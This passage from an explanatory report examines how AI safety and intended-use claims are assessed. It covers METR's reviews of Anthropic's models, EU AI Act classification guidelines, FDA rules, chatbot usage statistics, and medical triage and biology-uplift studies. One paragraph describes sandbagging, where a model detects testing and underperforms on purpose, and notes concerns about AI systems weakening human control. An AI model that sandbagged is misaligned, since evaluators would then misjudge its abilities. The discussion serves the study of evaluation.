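METR's two reviews of a different danger, that AI might automate research and development, show how quickly such a judgement can become outdated. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It thought Anthropic's own evidence, which included a small staff survey, was inadequate. Anthropic had reported a missing answer in the survey as a "no". METR agreed because of other evidence that the model couldn't do the work, including METR's own tests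 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

By November the margin had shrunk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR still thought they posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

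### What happens as models become more capable

If a developer calls a model safe because it can't do something, the developer has to make that argument again for each new version, and eventually a version may be able to do it. New tools can also give a model that ability without retraining.

The tests become less useful at the same time. When a model fails most of a hard test's tasks, testers can estimate roughly where its ability ends. When it passes nearly all of them, they learn only that its ability is at least as high as the hardest tasks require, while a safety argument must show that it is no higher than some level. METR's testers have run into a version of this problem. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

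A capable model might also recognise that it is being tested and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A failure would then be no evidence that the model lacks the ability. Anthropic lists related limitations of its assessment: its models may have stronger hidden abilities and notice tests more often than it believes, and they may change suddenly as they get larger. Sudden changes are a particular problem for anyone who hopes to stop just short of a dangerous ability, because the ability may not emerge gradually.

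Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer needs a different argument. The developer can argue that safeguards will prevent misuse, but safeguards are specific to each deployment. A developer might offer a model to the public with filters that block questions about dangerous viruses, and offer the same model without those filters to a few laboratories that study vaccines. An attacker who stole a researcher's password could then use the unfiltered model. The developer therefore has to assess each deployment separately, including who has access and who monitors its use, which means doing much of the work that the inability argument avoided.

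Alternatively, the developer can argue that the model is aligned and wouldn't help with an attack, or start one, in any deployment. This is also a claim about every use, but nobody yet knows how to establish it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that researchers have not settled on a way to measure whether more powerful systems would try to weaken people's control over them or take control themselves. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. Cotra also thinks nobody can confidently put a limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI systems might suddenly improve much faster by helping to build their successors.

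Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that outside auditors can solve this by checking companies' safety claims. Most of the claims are too vague to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators look for new evidence about the risk and publish as much as they can, so that other scientists can judge it and companies can eventually agree on standards to test against.

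## The view that the law should assign a use from marketing and foreseeable uses

If product law requires a maker to validate only the uses it names, the maker can avoid most of that work by naming none and selling an assistant for whatever the customer needs. To prevent this, some regulators and researchers want the law to assign a product a use based on its advertising, its design and what people will foreseeably do with it, even if the maker denies intending that use.

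Suppose the father chose his chatbot because an advertisement showed a parent asking it about a sick child. Most people would think the maker had offered it for that use, regardless of the terms of service. This would be less obvious if the maker had only advertised help with everyday questions.

### Laws that start from a purpose

The safety rules for many ordinary products depend on what the seller says the product is for. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, give the example of geotextiles, permeable fabrics that builders use to reinforce or drain the ground. The maker must meet one European standard if the fabric is for roads and another if it is for dams. Boine and Rolnick also describe a French court that cancelled the sale of a pony because it was two centimetres taller than advertised. The seller had offered it for competitions with a height limit,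 so it was unfit for that purpose, although the same mistake wouldn't undo most pony sales.

The European Commission built its 2021 proposal for the AI Act on the same idea. A system's intended purpose helped determine whether it was high-risk, and so whether its maker had to meet the strict safety requirements. The purpose also shaped those requirements. The maker had to test the system against metrics and thresholds that suited its purpose, but only as far as that purpose required. Boine and Rolnick suggest that checking for bias against protected groups might be enough for a program that sorts job applications.

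Boine, a legal scholar, and Rolnick, a computer scientist, argue that this approach suited statistical software with a single job, such as scoring how likely a defendant is to reoffend. But ten months before the proposal, OpenAI had released GPT-3, which Boine and Rolnick consider a system without an intended purpose. They attribute the mismatch to path dependence. The Commission had chosen its approach in a white paper before GPT-3 appeared, and kept to it.

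After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the drafters added rules for general-purpose systems and foundation models to a text organised around end uses. Boine and Rolnick compare this to fitting "a square peg into a round hole". The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, with duties that apply whatever the model is for. Finished systems such as chat assistants still fall into risk categories largely according to their intended purpose, so the problem of identifying that purpose returns when someone turns a model into a product.

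American regulators face a similar difficulty. In its 2024 paper, the FDA noted that a generative model's ability to take on diverse and new tasks can make the limits of a device's output uncertain. For example, a model trained to find tumour tissue in biopsy images might also work on other tissues and kinds of image. Unless the maker controls this well, the FDA may have trouble confirming the limits of the device's intended use, and then deciding its risk class and therefore which requirements apply.

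Boine and Rolnick treat a model that can do almost anything as having no purpose. In 2026 the Commission proposed nearly the opposite for finished products. If a company sells a system for use in almost any task, the system's purpose would include the dangerous uses too.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. Intentions that the provider doesn't state in those materials don't count.

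The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission would apply this definition. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product that needs an assessment by an outside body, as many medical devices do, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes recruitment and credit scoring. The general principles on intended purpose, in paragraphs 10 to 13, apply in both cases.

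Paragraph 10 separates the intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition falls outside it. An assistant is probably high-risk if sorting CVs is part of its intended purpose, but may not be if sorting CVs is only foreseeable misuse. Under paragraph 11, providers should therefore describe a system's functions and uses unambiguously, and list the contexts if there are several.

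Paragraph 12 covers systems with many purposes. If the provider's instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, sales materials and technical documentation present the system as broadly applicable and don't consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses, authorities will treat high-risk uses as part of its intended purpose. The Commission says this applies "in particular" where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

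Under the same paragraph, a provider can't avoid the high-risk category merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its overall presentation, examples or product positioning promotes them. Any limits have to be clear, concrete and coherent across all the materials. Under paragraph 13, the provider makes the assessment itself and the national authorities supervise it.

Under this rule, foreseeability strengthens the case against a provider that has presented its system broadly, but foreseeability alone doesn't make a use intended. If it did, paragraph 10 would have almost no foreseeable misuse to distinguish from intended use.

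DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes paragraph 12 as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. A provider might object that the Act refers to the use "specified" in its materials, and that a brochure doesn't specify recruitment if it never mentions it. This objection seems weak when the brochure offers help with any office task, since that includes recruitment, but it is stronger when the brochure is only vague. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

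### Three invented products

The first example is an open assistant, which its maker sells to companies and the public as help with any task, and whose documents exclude no uses. Under paragraph 12 its intended purpose includes sorting CVs and scoring borrowers, so it is high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare work for a human to assess. But the maker of such a general assistant could hardly claim that its task is narrow, and the exemption never covers listed systems that profile people.

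The second product's terms of service forbid medical use, but its advertisements show a woman photographing a rash and the assistant recommending a treatment. The disclaimer fails because the advertisements promote the use it forbids. Since general medical advice is not on the Annex III list, the product counts as high-risk only if it is also a medical device that needs an outside assessment under the EU's separate medical device rules. Software that recommends treatment for a particular patient usually meets that test.

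The third is a tool that helps companies write business letters. Its contract, manual and website all describe this use and exclude assessing job applicants, employees or borrowers. Its demonstrations show only letters. This product probably isn't high-risk, even if the model inside it could rank applicants well. If an employer used it to rank applicants, that would be a change of purpose, and the provider's duties could pass to the employer. But if the provider's salespeople showed customers how to rank applicants with it, the exclusions would no longer be consistent and might fail.

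All three products could run on the same model and have much the same abilities. Classifying them differently would still be consistent with the law on geotextiles, which applies different standards to the same fabric.

A maker could allow some uses in recruitment without its product being classed as high-risk. According to DLA Piper, the draft would generally not treat tools that plan interviews or find duplicate applications as high-risk, provided they don't affect the substance of decisions. Tools that score, filter or rank candidates would typically be high-risk. A maker couldn't avoid this by dividing the ranking among several small tools, because authorities would consider what the tools do together.

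In the earlier hypothetical, Microsoft's policy forbids customers from using Copilot to filter job applications. Under the draft, that policy would protect Microsoft only if its other materials were consistent with it. DLA Piper observes that many providers explicitly promote their general-purpose products for human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, all of which relate to the listed categories.

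### When the rules will apply

The Commission published the draft classification guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from FPF, a privacy think tank, lists the guidelines among the documents the Commission still has to issue. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, expects the final version by the end of the year (*EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, 2026). As of early December, the Commission doesn't appear to have adopted it.

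The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements. They will apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products, such as the second invented product, from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date must meet the requirements only if their designs later change significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An open assistant that gets a new model every few months might soon lose this exemption, depending on which changes count as significant.

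### Whether the user defines the purpose

A competing view is that the user of a general-purpose tool determines its purpose. DLA Piper starts from this position, reasoning that because the user decides the specific use of a system such as ChatGPT, the user defines the intended purpose "in the regulatory sense". On this view, an employer that sorts CVs with a chatbot is responsible for making sure it is fit for that task.

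This makes good practical sense because the employer knows which jobs it is filling, who applies and whether anyone checks the rankings, while the chatbot's maker knows none of this. The hospital with the discharge tool was in the same position as the employer. The pony case also fits, in a way, because the height limit mattered only for the purpose of that sale. Another seller could have sold the same pony to a family that just wanted to ride it.

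However, the wording of the AI Act favours the provider, since it defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends. A recital about safety components in the AI Omnibus likewise describes a system's intended purpose as "determined by the provider". DLA Piper accepts that paragraph 12 complicates its own starting point. It still reads the draft as largely confirming that whoever directs a specific high-risk use bears the burden, although makers of broadly marketed systems may now bear it too.

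The user-based view works best when the user is an organisation that can run tests. It works badly for the father, who can't validate a chatbot for childhood fevers. The AI Act's duties for users of AI systems also don't apply to personal, non-professional use. If he alone defined the purpose, nobody would have to show that the chatbot was safe for it. The maker also has much more control than he does over what the chatbot says about fevers and how it is advertised.

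Both could have duties, though, as the maker and the hospital did in the discharge example. A maker that promotes its assistant for recruitment could show that it works on a range of typical vacancies, and each employer could then check it on its own vacancies. The dispute is mostly about who has to act first when the maker has said almost nothing about use. In that case, the Commission's draft puts the burden on the maker.

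### Objective intent in the United States

In the United States, software is generally a medical device if it is intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Under the federal regulation on intended use, 21 CFR 801.4, this depends on the maker's objective intent, so a maker can't settle the matter by denying that it had a medical use in mind. The evidence can include the maker's words, the product's design, and the maker's knowledge that people are using the product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises.

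In 2021, the FDA limited the use of a company's knowledge as evidence of intended use. A company's knowledge that doctors are using its authorised device in a new way doesn't by itself give the device a new intended use. A general chatbot has no authorised medical use, so this exception doesn't obviously protect its maker. But the regulation doesn't specify how much weight such knowledge should carry, and knowing that customers ask about their symptoms may not be enough by itself to establish a medical intended use.

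Some medical researchers argue that chatbots that give medical advice are already devices under rules like these. Stephen Gilbert, who helped test the blood-pressure app with the "AI Doctor", argued this with other colleagues in *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (2023). In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter found that two popular language models readily gave the kind of advice that the FDA regulates when it comes from dedicated software.

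The argument is strong for the blood-pressure app, because calling a feature an "AI Doctor" is a claim about what it is for. It is weaker for a general chatbot. Weissman and colleagues showed what the models can do, which is different from what their makers intended. A model may give medical advice just because its training text contained a lot of medicine. There is much better evidence of intent if a company pays doctors to improve those answers and then publishes the model's scores on medical exams.

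The FDA wrote in 2024 that foundation models are generally not intended for use as devices, but that chatbots that diagnose or treat mental health conditions may meet the definition of a device. EU and US law would probably agree about the second invented product, because its advertisements promote a medical use, but they might well disagree about the open assistant. The Commission's draft requires a provider that sells a system for everything to exclude the high-risk uses, whereas the US rule requires evidence that the maker intended a medical use, and a promise to help with anything is weak evidence of that.

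### A duty without a method

When the law assigns a use, the maker still needs a way to validate it. If the maker of the open assistant accepts that its product is high-risk, it must show that the assistant performs well enough for its intended purpose, which includes every high-risk use the maker failed to exclude. The original list of high-risk uses, as Boine and Rolnick set it out, had 21 uses in eight areas, from assessing students to examining asylum applications. If each use needed as many cases as the discharge-letter comparison, the maker would need about 64,000 cases in each group (21 × 3,070).

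Even that would be too few, because recruitment alone covers hiring surgeons and hiring lorry drivers, and a tool might do well at one and badly at the other. Authorities can declare that the purpose covers all 21 uses, but that doesn't determine how often each use occurs. The maker therefore has to choose particular uses and test them separately, as supporters of validating deployments recommend.

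Technical standards were meant to help, because the law presumes a system meets the relevant requirements if it conforms to an official EU standard. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management (how a company organises its work), in October 2026. The others were still in development, and the Commission had not yet asked for any for general-purpose models.

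The Commission is also preparing a form for certain organisations that will have to assess a high-risk system's effects on people's fundamental rights before deploying it. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on a draft until 15 January 2027. The form may help an employer that already knows it wants to sort CVs, but it won't help the maker of the open assistant decide how to test for uses that its customers haven't chosen yet.

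For many makers, the cheapest response to the draft would be to rewrite their materials. The open assistant's maker could stop promoting it for recruitment, add the same exclusions to every document and avoid the high-risk requirements without running any tests. Employers would at least no longer be told that it was suitable for hiring. But some would probably still use it to sort CVs, and it would be no better at the task.

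Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Omnibus has banned companies from marketing AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this. It also covers any system for which such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. A provider therefore can't defend itself by showing that it intended something else.

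This rule comes closer to supplying a method. Authorised testers can try to make the system produce the banned material, and the provider must have state-of-the-art safeguards that demonstrably prevent it or make it sufficiently unlikely. Such testing is feasible because a tester can usually recognise the harm in the output itself. But a tester who reads one rejected job application usually can't tell whether the system was unfair without knowing what the job required and how the system ranked the other applicants.

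## How much real use falls outside any validated purpose

Regulators could treat uses that nobody has tested, like the father's, as exceptions if they are rare. But if people rely on general-purpose models this way every day, rules built on approved uses will miss much of what the models do.

### Out-of-context use and unvalidated use

It is usually clear when someone uses an ordinary device outside its validated context. The Malmö trial tested its software on standard mammograms, so a clinic that ran it on tomosynthesis scans would be using it outside that context. An open assistant may have no validated context. Its maker may not have stated a narrow purpose either, in which case the father didn't depart from one.

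"Unvalidated use" describes his case better. It means only that nobody has shown that the product is good enough for that task under those conditions. Researchers could in principle count such use without first determining what the maker intended.

A developer can invite a use that nobody has validated. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a dedicated health and wellness section in ChatGPT (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). Since July, US users have been able to link their medical records (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Someone who asks ChatGPT to explain a lab result is using it as OpenAI intends, but OpenAI's intention isn't evidence that ChatGPT explains lab results well enough.

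The unvalidated share of use is easy to define. Let P(u) again be the share of all use that use u makes up, and let V(u) be 1 if somebody has validated the product for that use and 0 if nobody has. The unvalidated share is

U = Σ P(u)(1 − V(u))

If nobody has validated a chatbot for any purpose, all of its use is unvalidated by definition, whether people ask for a soup recipe or about chest pain. A more informative measure is the share of use that would normally need validation if a company sold a separate product for it, which would include interpreting lab results but not providing recipes.

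### What people use chatbots for

The best-known usage study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), comes from OpenAI and academic economists. It classified a representative sample of conversations and tracked ChatGPT's growth up to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives the sample size as 1.5 million conversations.

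David Deming, one of the economists, explained the method in his newsletter, forklightning. The language model GPT-5 sorted each message into one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The researchers checked its labels against human judgements on a separate set of chats. Practical guidance made up 28.3% of messages, writing 28.1%, seeking information 21.3% and computer programming only 4.2%.

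About 73% of messages had nothing to do with work. This matters for the proposal to validate each deployment, because someone chatting at home has no hospital or employer to run the tests.

OpenAI has continued to publish usage data. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, while coding help has fallen to 4.6%.

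The mix of uses also changes from day to day. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), personal use of Claude rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people ask more about medical issues, investments and emotional support. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A model's overall failure rate could therefore differ between weekdays and weekends even if the model stayed the same.

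No small group of tasks accounts for most of the use. The ten most common tasks on Claude's consumer site made up 19% of traffic in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Validating Claude for all ten would still leave 81% of that traffic uncovered. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) attributes the change to an increase in personal questions about topics such as sports and home maintenance, and links this pattern to later adopters bringing a wider range of tasks.

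### Health questions

Health is the best-documented area in which a dedicated product would often need validation. *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (OpenAI, 2026) reports counts of messages in the company's own logs. *State of the Prompt* (Rutgers University) uses a year of ChatGPT conversations that volunteers shared with researchers. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of US adults, and *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Way and colleagues, 2026) analyses conversations with Microsoft's assistant.

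| Source | Data | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT messages worldwide | More than 5% are about healthcare |
| Rutgers University | 3.4 million conversations of 65,689 US adults, July 2025 to June 2026 | Health is the main subject of 10.2%, and 22% are about health on a wider count that includes emotional support |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | Survey of 3,488 US adults, June 2026 | 34% use chatbots for health, 25% to find the cause of symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor |
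| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | Over 500,000 health conversations with Copilot, January 2026 | Nearly one in five involve personal symptoms or conditions |

The percentages differ partly because OpenAI counted messages worldwide, while the Rutgers researchers counted whole conversations in one country and used a broader definition of health.

A small share of messages can also come from a large share of users. In January, OpenAI reported that one in four of its more than 800 million regular users asked about healthcare each week, and more than 40 million did so every day. By July the weekly number had passed 300 million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026), a Chinese news report.

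OpenAI's own survey found that three in five US adults had used AI tools for health in the previous three months, while only 34% told Pew that they ever used chatbots for the reasons it listed. Pew's figure seems more reliable, because its sample represents the adult population and a survey by the investment firm Rock Health produced a similar figure. Health Populi's *Consumer adoption of AI for health and self care* (2026) reports that use of chatbots for health information in the Rock Health survey doubled from 16% in 2024 to 32% in 2025.

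We can use the Rutgers figures to roughly estimate how much use might need validation. In about a quarter of the health conversations on the wider count, people ask about a symptom or condition, which is 5.5% of all conversations (0.25 × 22%). Politics, government or law come up in 7.8% of conversations, and 53% of these concern the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation, or about 4.1% of the total. If the two groups don't overlap, they make up nearly one conversation in ten. Some of these questions are trivial, and the estimate leaves out other serious subjects such as investments, but questions of this kind are clearly not rare.

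### How many doctors use consumer chatbots

In 2026, 72% of physicians used AI in practice, according to an American Medical Association figure cited in *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* (Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on patient privacy. The paper notes that the figure includes administrative work. It isn't specific to consumer chatbots, so it could count both a doctor who dictates notes into a tool the hospital bought and tested and one who pastes a patient's symptoms into a free chatbot.

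In the AMA's earlier results, 21% of physicians used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes in 2024, but only 12% used it to help with a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before, according to OpenAI's health report. The total share of physicians using AI that year is uncertain because OpenAI gives 66% and Weatherhead and colleagues give 48%, both citing the AMA.

Weatherhead and colleagues also cite a survey across 21 countries in which 76.2% of healthcare professionals had used ChatGPT, though some may have used it only outside work. Other surveys they cite found widespread unsanctioned use of consumer AI tools in hospitals, often called "shadow AI". Doctors' use of untested consumer tools is therefore probably common, but none of these figures measures how often doctors rely on one when treating a patient.

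### What the FDA has authorised

In June 2026, about 1,450 AI-enabled devices had US marketing authorisation, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Apparently none used generative AI. The total has since passed 1,500, according to MedTech Dive, and still includes no generative device unless UpDoc's tool counts as one.

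Most of the authorised devices reached the market by a route that requires a new device to be substantially equivalent, including in its intended use, to one already on sale. It would be hard to find an equivalent device for a chatbot that answers any health question.

Some generative products are getting closer to authorisation. In March 2026 the FDA gave a patient-facing application from RecovryAI a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but doesn't permit sale. It has given the same designation to tools that interpret chest X-rays and draft the radiology report. Limbic, which uses an AI voice to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by phone, is in an FDA pilot that lets companies collect real-world data without prior authorisation.

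However, the FDA's list is an incomplete record of validation. The legal definition of a medical device excludes software for administrative support or healthy lifestyles, and some software that helps doctors make decisions. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Some hospitals also run their own tests, as the Dutch hospital did with its discharge summaries.

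Those tests don't cover what most patients use at home. In the Rock Health survey, ChatGPT was the most popular chatbot for health information, followed by Gemini. All the others had shares in the low single digits.

### Gaps in the usage data

A conversation's topic reveals little about its stakes. Deming's "practical guidance" category includes workout routines, which could be for a healthy student or someone recovering from a heart attack. A translation might be of a menu or a surgical consent form. Deming warned that "you rarely see the full context behind a user query".

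The largest datasets also leave out many workplaces. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's continuing series understates use at work and in education because it covers only consumer plans. *Chatbot health use reveals personal and practical needs* reports that the Copilot study excluded enterprise, educational and commercial accounts. Neither dataset would include a doctor who asks about a patient through a hospital's account.

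Companies mostly study their own logs, and outsiders usually can't repeat the analysis. Six of the seven people who wrote the 2025 ChatGPT study (Chatterji et al.) listed OpenAI as an affiliation. OpenAI also has an interest in how regulators interpret its health figures. In the report that contains those figures, it urges the FDA to clarify the route to market for consumer AI devices and argues that testing them on every potential disease is "neither feasible nor necessary".

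The Rutgers project, an independent check, found a larger share of health use than OpenAI did. But its panel members all agreed to share their conversations, and people with embarrassing medical questions may have been less willing to join.

### The case that much of it is harmless

Deming told the Harvard Gazette (*The fear*, 2025) that ChatGPT use was "more wholesome and practical than I expected". Tutoring and teaching made up 10.2% of messages in his study, and more than half of the writing requests were to edit, critique or translate existing text. Someone who asks for a shorter version of their own email can judge the result, and requiring validation for this use would be expensive and prevent very little harm.

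People can't check medical answers as easily, but they seem to value them. In Pew's survey, 47% of those who used chatbots for health found the information extremely or very helpful, and another 48% found it somewhat helpful. This is evidence of satisfaction more than of accuracy, since people might also be grateful for a reassuring answer that is wrong.

A better argument is that many people would otherwise search the web or get no advice at all. In Pew's survey, 22% of adults said they used chatbots for health information because it cost little or nothing. OpenAI found that seven in ten health conversations took place outside clinic hours, which it defined as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., but 62.5% would fall outside those hours if conversations were spread evenly through the day. Lack of access can't be the whole explanation, because 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with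 28% of lower-income adults.

Unvalidated use can still help someone in an emergency. OpenAI describes the case of Ayrin Santoso of San Francisco, whose mother in Indonesia suddenly lost vision in one eye. The family blamed fatigue, but ChatGPT warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. A blood-pressure reading supported the warning, and the mother went to hospital. She has since recovered 95% of the vision in that eye.

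OpenAI chose this story, and a few good outcomes can't show how often the advice is bad. If one in 1,000 of the 40 million people who ask each day got a valuable warning and one in 10,000 got a dangerous answer, 40,000 people would be helped and 4,000 endangered every day. Both rates are invented, and researchers can't work out the real ones from usage logs, which don't record what happened to people afterwards.

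## Whether test results carry over from one use to another

Experiments can show whether chatbots leave people better or worse off, and can provide evidence on a disagreement between the five positions. People who would test a model without a stated use need the results to hold in uses nobody has tried, while people who would validate each deployment expect that the results often won't carry over. Several teams, mostly in medicine, have compared models' test results with what happens when people use them.

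### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the father's situation, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of an illness and asked them to act as though they had it at home. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

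The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a site they trusted, such as the NHS website. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers. The researchers also tested the models alone by giving them the complete scenarios.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right action when given the full scenario |
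|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using the models did worse than the models alone. Whichever model they used, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, compared with an average of 94.9% for the models alone. They chose the right action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, compared with an average of 56.3% for the models alone.

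The people who used their own methods had 1.76 times the model users' odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the model users' answers were right, about 47% of the other group's were. The groups didn't differ significantly in choosing the right action. These results weaken the argument that a chatbot is at least better than searching the web, although they don't apply to people who would otherwise get no advice.

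A rough calculation shows where the models' knowledge got lost. Let *k* be the chance that a model names a relevant condition when it has all the facts, *s* the fraction of this that survives the conversation, and *t* the fraction of good suggestions that end up in the person's answer. The share of people who name a relevant condition is then about

*k* × *s* × *t*

On average, *k* was 0.949. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 68.6% of conversations, so *s* was 0.72, and *t* was at most about 0.5. Even a model with perfect knowledge (*k* = 1) would have raised the result only to about 36% if *s* and *t* had stayed the same.

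The transcripts help to explain both losses. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out important information. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant, and people were hardly any better at picking out the right ones. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

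Tests without human users didn't predict these failures. The researchers gave the models 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenarios. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, but its performance on a scenario was unrelated to how well people did.

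The participants weren't ill, and the researchers paid them £2.25 each. A worried father might describe his daughter's symptoms more fully than a participant describing an imaginary headache, or he might panic and leave out more. The scenarios also covered only ten fairly common conditions.

### Triage tests and their formats

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how urgently ChatGPT Health told people to seek care. The test was published within two months of OpenAI announcing the product. They used 60 case descriptions in 16 versions each and compared the 960 answers with the urgency levels that three physicians had chosen. ChatGPT Health rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent, according to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General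 Public Fall Short*, an article from the AAFP, a US association of family doctors.

ChatGPT recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but underestimated the urgency of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and of early respiratory failure. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) also reports that its advice was much more likely to become less urgent when symptoms were played down (odds ratio 11.7).

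The 52% figure rests on only four emergency descriptions, according to Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The 16 versions of these descriptions produced 64 answers, of which 33 were not urgent enough.

The researchers gave the original 60 descriptions to six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not to ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available where they worked. The original test required the model to answer with one of four letters and didn't let it ask questions. In that format, 17% of the six models' answers about the four emergencies weren't urgent enough. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions in a patient's voice and let the models answer freely, the figure was 50%. All of those inadequate answers recommended same-day care, but they counted as not urgent enough because the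 scale had no level between going to an emergency department now and seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

An earlier experiment with an asthma attack had the opposite result. When GPT-5.2 had to answer with a letter, it chose the emergency option in 4 of 25 runs, but in free text it recommended emergency care in all 25. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in none of its letter answers and all 25 of its free-text answers, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

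A test result may therefore not hold for the same model and the same illness when the form of the answer changes. No simple adjustment would correct for this, because the direction of the change varied. Neither team tested real users, so these results don't show whether a person who reads "get seen today" would seek care that day.

### Novices in a laboratory

Because tests differ from real use, they can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. By mid-2025 the best models outperformed experts on some written biology tests, and companies and governments worried that the models would help amateurs make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models helped beginners in a real laboratory.

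The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave a random half of them internet access but no language models. The rest had internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

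Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). These successes are too few to show whether the models helped or hurt. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The partial results slightly favoured the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the people with models reached the step. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

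The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often supplied the wrong genetic sequences and reagents for another task. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show people what to do with their hands.

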